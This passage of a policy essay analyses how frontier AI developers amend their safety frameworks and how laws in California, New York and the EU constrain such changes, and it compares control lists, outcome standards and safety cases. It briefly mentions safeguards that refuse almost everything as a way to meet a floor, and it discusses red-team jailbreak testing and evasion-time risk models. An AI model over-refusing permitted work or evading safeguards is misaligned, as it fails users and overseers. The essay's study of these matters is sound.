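But the review can come late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before the board and the Trust receive it. The reviewers get it up to a week later and have 30 days to comment, so their objections could appear five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. The Trust's new powers also cover Risk Reports, not amendments, so even with them it could not have vetoed the May 2025 change or sent it to outside experts for review.

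OpenAI gives its board a smaller role. The company's leaders decide on changes to its framework, as they do on safeguards, and the board can only reverse their decisions afterwards. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind made a similar promise in the September 2025 edition of its own framework, and said it would act sooner if it had reason to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, had become inadequate. Neither company promised to give notice before a change takes effect.

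### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Developers have also reserved the right to do less if a competitor does less. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy always contained such language, although many readers thought the company had made a commitment it could not back out of.

The language in RSP 2.2 is in a footnote to the amendment procedure. OpenAI's version is in the main text of its 2025 framework and has more conditions.

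| | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | A rival has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | A rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards |
| Evidence needed | None specified | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it |
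| Limit on the reduction | None specified | It must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival |
| What the company owes the public | An acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate | An acknowledgement that it has made the change, and information showing that it is still more protective than the rival |

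The argument for such clauses is about marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can get detailed help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, strong safeguards on an equally capable model prevent very little harm. The careful company may also lose customers, and with them its influence over how the industry treats safety. A published clause also makes the company explain itself when it might otherwise weaken its safeguards under pressure and say nothing.

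This argument is a problem because every company can make it. In a hypothetical industry of four equally capable developers, the first drops its safeguards and adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each of the other three then calculates that doing the same would add only 0.2 points, which it considers small. Together they add 0.6 points, more than half the first developer's increase. Each also has a commercial reason to judge its rivals' safeguards harshly, and it cannot inspect them.

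OpenAI's conditions deal with part of this problem. Requiring safeguards to stay stronger than a rival's is a weak limit, since a company that blocks 95 per cent of attacks could fall to 60 per cent if its rival blocks only half. The condition against meaningfully increasing the overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful. Anthropic's footnote was looser than OpenAI's conditions because it allowed the company to act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do.

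RSP 3.0 turned the arrangement round. Before, Anthropic had a general duty with an exception for reckless rivals. Appendix A of the new policy contains duties that apply only if rivals are behind or careful:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
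- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless or hard to assess. Anthropic may then delay but is not required to. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position in February 2025, when it described some of its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

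RSP 3.0 added one real check by giving the Trust a veto over some decisions to go ahead. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', as far as the company knows them. However, the board could abolish the veto by an ordinary amendment, which only requires it to consult the Trust.

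A developer can avoid the conditions that all these clauses place on lowering a standard by using an ordinary amendment to redefine what the standard covers. In May 2025 Anthropic argued that the threats did not call for protection against the excluded insiders. Because it did not claim that a rival had made the change necessary, it did not have to make the acknowledgement or do the lobbying that its footnote on competitors would have required.

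### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

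This deadline is looser than Anthropic's own rule because it is counted from the date of the change. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025 and Anthropic had followed only the statute, it could have amended the footnote on 14 May, released Opus 4 on 22 May and waited until 13 June to tell the public. It might also have argued that it didn't have to report the amendment at all, since it described it as "a minor revision" and the statute requires reporting only for material changes.

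The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), but the protection it describes does not have to be strong. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic could have met the requirement by describing its controls on basic insiders and stating that its safeguards did not cover anyone else with access.

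SB 53 would have mattered more in the weeks before the amendment. If Anthropic was then in breach of the old footnote, it would also have been breaking the law, and the new wording would not have undone the violation. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and employers cannot retaliate against staff who report dangerous activity. An engineer who knew that the company had missed its old standard would have had a channel for reporting it. For the smallest developer covered, though, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and paying it may be cheaper than delaying a launch.

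A legal duty to keep their own promises also gives companies a reason to draft those promises cautiously. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had written a clause about misalignment safeguards that was definite enough to argue over. Companies' lawyers may advise writing fewer such clauses. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, so an amendment to the RSP itself might not trigger SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

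New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same on these points. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must follow their published frameworks and justify material changes. The amendment gave them 30 days to publish such changes, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which described the amendment before it was final. The state can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original Act allowed ten times as much. A new state office can also make rules, and it might use that power to define a material change.

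Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach of all three states, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a fair reason to let developers choose their safeguards, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be able to rely on weaker safeguards before publishing them.

### The European Code of Practice

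The European Union comes closest to regulating the substance of safeguard requirements. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025.

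A signatory must keep its framework up to date and assess it at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework or its own adherence to it has been seriously undermined. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The signatory must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of confirming the update.

The Code also requires a security goal that names the attackers a developer intends to stop, which must include insiders. Its listed measures include background checks on people who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Anthropic put almost exactly this group out of scope, so a signatory would struggle to defend a goal that covered only employees without access. The signatory could still argue about how much protection is needed against insiders with access, because the Code lets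 developers use other measures that achieve the same end.

Timing is less of an obstacle to a late change. If Anthropic had confirmed its amendment on 14 May under these rules, the AI Office could have received it as late as 21 May, the day before the launch. The Code does not require developers to wait for a reply, though the Office could have objected afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

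| Rule | In force | Duty when the text changes | Maximum penalty | Effect on an amendment like that of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2 | May 2025 to February 2026 | Publish before it takes effect, with a changelog | None | Allowed |
| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation | Allowed, but an earlier breach would be punishable |
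| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish material changes and a justification (within 30 days in the draft amendment) | $1 million, then $3 million | Allowed, but an earlier breach would be punishable |
| EU Code and AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Explain the change and send the text to the AI Office within five business days | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Open to challenge, probably after release |

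### Would notice, audits or published findings help?

A notice period would be the most direct limit on late changes. With 30 days' notice, the amendment published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June. For its 22 May launch, Anthropic would have had to meet the old footnote's requirement, rely on interim measures or postpone by about three weeks. Critics such as Greenblatt would have made their case before the release instead of the day after it.

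One objection is that a company sometimes needs to drop a requirement quickly, for example because a control blocks urgent repairs. RSP 2.2 already allowed for that through its interim measures. A harder problem is deciding which changes need notice. If only weakening a requirement needs notice, a developer can call its amendment a clarification, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it narrowed its promise about states. A rule that every change needs notice would be simpler. It would do little harm, because a developer can install a stronger control at any time without first changing its policy.

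Someone independent has to see a company's records to check whether it met the old standard while that standard applied, because notice of a change doesn't show this. The outside reviewer who checks Anthropic's procedures each year could have checked what security was in place on the day the company concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3, since whether a safeguard was in place on time is at least partly a question of procedure. Neither RSP 2.2 nor the current version commits Anthropic to publishing the reviewer's findings.

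California has so far avoided requiring audits. To placate opponents of SB 53, lawmakers removed its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted. Two newer laws build up a supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved verifiers, with criteria due by 1 May 2027, and lets courts consider their audits in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

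That may change soon. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make independent verification compulsory and whether to place auditors inside companies. By early December the state's Attorney General had helped introduce a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation. Moses warns that any binding safety requirement would face federal resistance, since a Justice Department task force already targets California's AI laws.

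Audits are more useful when the developer has committed to particular measures or to defending against named attackers, and least useful when the only test is whether its leaders find the argument for its safeguards strong. An auditor inspecting Anthropic's security in April 2025 would first have had to decide what "most insider risk" meant, and could reasonably have reached a different answer from the company's.

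Publishing compliance findings would be easier than either remedy, yet Anthropic has moved away from it. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic promised to periodically release information on internal reports of possible non-compliance. Under the current policy, it "may provide public notice" of a report if it finds the report substantiated and the problem involves a material safety risk. Its Risk Reports must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous edition. This restores some of the lost disclosure, but it compares current practice with earlier practice, not with the policy.

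A developer could add a sentence to every amendment stating whether it had complied with the old requirement until the day it was replaced. In May 2025, this would have answered Greenblatt's main question. Thieves would learn very little from the sentence, and a company with a security gap could wait to publish it until the gap was closed. The sentence would also carry some legal weight because, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the RAISE Act prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements.

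## Can safeguard requirements be fixed in advance?

Amending a safeguard requirement late does the most harm when the original requirement was worth keeping. If the original was mistaken, changing it may be right, even if the timing looks bad. Limits on amendments therefore leave open how much a developer can sensibly decide before it has the model.

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and principles (also called standards). A rule prescribes or forbids a specific behaviour, such as driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway. A principle sets an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to work out what it requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. It treats rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum and argues that each requirement should be placed on it separately.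 A control list is near the rule end, and OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is near the other. An outcome standard can fall anywhere between them, depending on how precisely it describes the outcome.

### The case for settling them early

A year before a launch, a developer doesn't know whether a strict requirement will cost it anything. In the final weeks, it can calculate what each day of delay would cost, and the leaders who judge the safeguards usually want the launch to go ahead. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and in that situation they advise regulators either to write more specific requirements or to closely supervise how companies interpret general ones.

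*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable thresholds, its competitors feel pressure to match it. The paper proposes a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, which any company may exceed. The proposal covers the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, but a company that adopts weak safeguards puts similar pressure on its competitors.

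A board can still amend a voluntary policy at short notice, but if the policy's requirements are published, it has to lower them publicly. Without a published requirement, the company could build weaker safeguards than it had planned and nobody outside would know.

Early requirements also direct investment. Schuett and colleagues note that legal certainty can encourage companies to invest for the longer term. This matters more for safeguards that take longer to build. Anthropic can retrain a classifier guard in under an hour, but a company has to start long before it needs the result if it wants to change how all its researchers access the model weights or defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic no longer specifies detailed safeguards for future models, but it still counts the "forcing function" of its old policy as one of the policy's successes.

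The last argument is that compliance with a specific rule is easier to check than compliance with a principle. New laws increasingly rely on companies' own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues had to apply 65 weighted criteria to work out what twelve of these frameworks commit the companies to. Where no requirement exists, companies and officials improvise. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls the restricted release of Mythos Preview an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. US officials also had to improvise when they later came to doubt the safeguards on Fable 5.

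### The case for waiting

Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules work best when people understand a risk well and know what reduces it. The drafters of the US biosafety levels could study the pathogens before writing the rules. Those levels, on which Anthropic loosely modelled its own tiers, even cover where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks.

Protection against misuse is much less settled. For several years, developers mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on people's ratings of their answers. By 2024, some research suggested that intervening in a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise standards bodies to set objectives, such as a given level of robustness to jailbreaks, rather than name the practices that developers must use against misuse. Later developments support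 this advice. Two years later, Anthropic's safeguards began with a check on the model's internal signals, which few drafters in 2024 would have included in a list of required practices.

They place security controls nearer the middle of the spectrum. The details are complex, and attacks specific to AI are still poorly understood, but national security experts have long experience of stopping spies and thieves. Long preparation also matters most for security. For both reasons, security is the better candidate for setting detailed requirements early.

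Anthropic's changelog contains examples of early rules that went wrong, although they concern capability tests rather than safeguards. In 2023 the company promised a full round of tests every three months. A year later it extended the interval to six months because frequent testing was taking time away from more thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between its models and the danger level, because there was not yet enough science to justify a precise figure. It had made early signs of self-replication a trigger for ASL-3, partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more, but later decided that they did not call for ASL-3. This evidence is not neutral, because Anthropic is judging rules that it found inconvenient, but its complaint about frequent testing is specific and plausible.

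Governments have had similar trouble. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants and started moving towards principles in the 1990s. By then, the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and had a reputation for being too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators. This weakens the case for governments writing detailed rules, but not for companies writing their own.

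Rules also encourage companies to comply with the wording without serving the purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as a stark example. But Volkswagen cheated by making its cars run more cleanly during official tests that measured emissions, so the warning applies equally to an outcome standard with a predictable test. An AI developer could train its safeguards on the questions it expects from the red team and pass without being much safer.

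Most of these objections apply to fixing methods. They are weaker against fixing whom the safeguards must stop, or the date after which the text can't change. Schuett and colleagues also prefer principles on the condition that regulators have access to companies' information and the power to correct bad practice, perhaps with permanent desks in developers' offices. They expect requirements to become more rule-like as good practice emerges, and they add that a heavier use of rules might be better if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. When Anthropic loosened its safeguard requirements in October 2024, it gained flexibility without this kind of supervision. Schuett and colleagues' argument gives little support to a flexible standard that only the company interprets.

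### How a safety case turns test results into a risk estimate

A developer that wants to keep its methods open still needs some way of deciding whether they are good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from a British government body that tests frontier models, sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions.
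2. Describe the safeguards the system will have.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

The first step can stay fixed while the second changes. The fifth step is the difficult one, because the list doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* splits this problem into choosing a measure of a safeguard and setting a threshold on that measure for a given level of risk.

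*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one answer for an imaginary developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those a novice would need to make. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give. The results produce a curve showing how much time an attacker must spend to get a given number of requests answered.

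Some safeguards would disrupt the test. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, for example, the testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

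The next step converts time into risk. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly harm as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds. (The published formula for the first case uses the success curve for an unguarded model, which looks like a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for it.)

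Safeguards lower the risk by delaying attackers. If a project needs *r* answers and an attacker can use *Q* of them a day, an unguarded model provides them in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, getting the same answers takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards. Some attackers will give up before then.

In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000. Each needs 50 answers from the model, can use one a day, and has a 1 per cent chance of success once they have all 50. The safeguards add two days per answer. The developer has promised that its model will add no more than 50 expected deaths a year.

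| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected deaths a year | Deaths the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Not applicable | Not applicable | 10 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 50 | 40% | 400 | 390 |
| Guarded model | 150 | 5% | 50 | 40 |
| Guarded model with a public universal jailbreak | 60 | 35% | 350 | 340 |

The guarded model passes, but a public jailbreak would undo nearly all the benefit of the safeguards, so the developer must also promise to respond in time. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder for the response time. They simulated all the safeguards failing suddenly, and in their example the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers who started after the failure still needed time to finish. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes only days.

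The weak point is the column on persistence. If experts thought that 10 per cent of attackers, instead of 5 per cent, would keep going for 150 days, the guarded model would add 90 deaths and fail. Nobody can run an experiment to show which figure is right. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and expert assessment is the only evidence listed for several of the claims in their safety case. They suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

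Another claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by judging that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. But safeguards can also be missing without an outsider's involvement, as when Anthropic's contractor platform went without its biological safeguards for eleven months.

More recent work suggests that the numbers are still too uncertain to serve as a public limit. Anterola and colleagues used a related calculation of expected harm to compare companies' thresholds. For hacking, they could produce illustrative figures, but their evidence was weakest on how far restrictions on access reduce the harm, which matters most for safeguards. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any figure. Outsiders therefore can't yet check a developer's promise to keep expected deaths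 below a set number. A developer could instead promise something its testers can measure, such as the time needed to evade the safeguards, and publish the risk model to explain why it chose that number.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, would probably resist replacing safety cases with fixed limits. They work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for industries such as nuclear power, and they criticise an earlier proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards. They think a safety case should keep changing for as long as the system exists, and that safety cases suit regulators who set goals and leave the methods open. But a safety case can still include a fixed limit, if the argument has to show, among other things, that the limit is met.

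Their other criticism supports starting early. Most safety cases for frontier AI, they argue, try to show that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one of the checks. A safety case written in the week of launch risks becoming "paper safety", a document that formalizes a decision somebody has already made. If developers begin the safety case before training, it could still lead them to change the training data.

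### A new defence and a launch deadline

The three forms of requirement can be compared by testing each against the same two events. A hypothetical developer expects its next model to be able to help novices make biological weapons. It could write its requirement as a control list ("separate classifiers will check every input and every output"), an outcome standard ("a skilled red-teamer will need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak"), or a safety case that an independent reviewer must accept.

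Six months before launch, its engineers build a better defence that sends only suspicious exchanges to a single guard model, as Anthropic's 2026 system does. Ten days before launch, a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak in 25 hours.

| Form | The new defence | The jailbreak before launch | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Breaks the rule, although it protects better | No obstacle, since the listed classifiers are running | What counts as a separate classifier, or as checking |
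| Outcome standard | Allowed once it passes the test | The model fails until the developer fixes the problem and tests again | Who does the testing, with what tools, and what counts as universal |
| Safety case | Allowed once the developer revises the argument and the evidence | The developer must lower its estimate of evasion time and recalculate the risk | Every estimate in the risk model, and the choice of reviewer |

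The control list is wrong in both cases. A developer could avoid the first mistake by allowing equivalent measures, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as equivalent, which would make the list less certain.

The outcome standard does better, as long as it includes a number. If it required only that the safeguards be "robust", the developer could decide after seeing the result that 25 hours was robust enough. Even with a number, the developer's staff might argue that the red-teamer was unusually skilled or that the answers were not detailed enough to count, but the developer can settle most of these points before testing starts.

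A safety case copes best with the new defence, but it is also the easiest to adjust toward a desired conclusion under a deadline. The developer can disclose the jailbreak, include the 25 hours, and then revise its estimate of how many attackers would persist, possibly for good reasons. A good reviewer would ask why that estimate changed in the same week. The developer could make such revisions harder by fixing both the estimates and the threshold before it sees the test results.

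### Mixed designs

A developer can set a minimum level of robustness in advance and leave the methods open, as Anthropic has done since February 2026 by promising safeguards at least as robust as its first ones. The developer can then adopt better defences without amending the requirement. But such a promise needs to specify which attacks the safeguards must withstand, because automated attacks can now outdo those by human experts. If the promise covers only the attacks of 2025, actual protection can decline while the company keeps it, whereas covering current attacks requires the company to keep improving its safeguards.

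A single floor may also be too low for later models. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends specifying how requirements will strengthen as a model becomes more helpful within the same tier. This would avoid making one standard cover every model up to the next threshold, as the ASL-3 standard had to. GovAI also wants developers to report on each major way of deploying a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It wants them to publish how often the safeguards block harmless questions as well, because a developer could otherwise satisfy any floor by refusing almost everything.

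Another design specifies the attacker that safeguards must withstand and leaves the choice of controls open, as RAND's security levels do. GovAI sketches similar "safeguard levels" for misuse, which would show whether a deployment is safe enough against different kinds of attacker. It helps to describe attackers by their budget, numbers and time, because the standard then becomes stricter without redrafting as better hacking tools make a $10,000 attack more dangerous. A company might dislike this because it could fall below the standard without changing anything. Changing the definition of the attacker is also the easiest way to weaken the whole requirement, as Anthropic did with insiders in May 2025, so the definition needs the most protection from late amendment.

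A cutoff could provide that protection. The developer may revise its requirements freely until a set date or event, after which the version in force applies to that model even if the board later adopts a different one. A calendar date is easy to check but might fall after a dangerous model arrives. An early-warning test is tied to the model's abilities, but the company decides when to run it. Using whichever comes first reduces both problems. Anthropic's abandoned promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 was a similar deadline, but it set only when the text was due and did not prevent later changes.

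The invented developer could combine all of these.

| Part | Wording | Changes after the text is final |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Some automated check will cover every conversation, on every platform where the model runs | Only to strengthen it |
| Attacker | Five people with biology training, $50,000, three months and current automated tools will fail to find a universal jailbreak | Only to strengthen it |
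| Controls | The developer chooses the guards, account checks and patching methods | At any time, if new tests show that protection is at least as good |
| Date | The text becomes final at the first early warning, or six months before the planned release if that comes first | None for this model |

Under this text, the engineers could install their new defence as soon as it passed the tests. The jailbreak found ten days before launch would stop the release, and the developer couldn't avoid that by redefining the attacker.

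The drawback is that the developer may have promised too much, as Anthropic might have done with its demanding October 2024 target for its guards. A final text therefore needs an exception controlled by someone with no stake in the launch. The exception could require the developer to show why the target was unreasonable and to restrict the model to vetted users in the meantime. If companies used it for every launch, the date would no longer constrain them.

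### Learning or lowering the bar?

Without a final date, outsiders have to judge each amendment for themselves. Four questions help.

- **Direction.** Does the new text allow anything that the old one prohibited? A narrower scope counts as looser, even if the remaining wording is firmer.
- **Timing.** Was a model close to the threshold, or a launch close at hand?
- **New evidence.** Has the company learned something since it wrote the old text, and does it justify a change of this size?
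- **The old bar.** Did the company meet the old requirement until the day it changed?

A looser rule can still be an honest correction. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, but it did so after a year of using the original rule and gave a reason that people who run such tests could assess. The questions are most useful together, because an innocent answer to one can explain a suspicious answer to another.

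Suppose a developer has promised to fix any universal jailbreak within three days. Three weeks before it releases its first model above the biological weapons threshold, it changes the limit to ten days. It explains that hurried fixes had reopened older jailbreaks, and that a novice would need at least 60 days of help to build a weapon.

The change loosens the requirement, and its timing is bad. The developer had compared fixes finished in three days with fixes finished in five. One in five of the three-day fixes had reopened an old jailbreak, and none of the five-day fixes had. This was new evidence that the old rule was doing some harm. But it supports a limit of five days, not ten, and the developer already knew about the 60 days when it wrote the original promise. It also had the results for four months before it acted on them.

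The last question is the most damaging. Of the developer's six most recent fixes, two met the three-day limit and the others took five, six, seven and eight days, but all six would have met the new limit. What the developer learned justifies two of the seven added days, while the other five mostly make its existing performance acceptable.

A better amendment would have kept the three-day limit for containing a jailbreak, for example by suspending the affected feature, and allowed five days for the permanent fix. The developer could have published this amendment four months earlier, along with its test results and its record. The developer would still have had to work faster, because three of its last six fixes took longer than five days.
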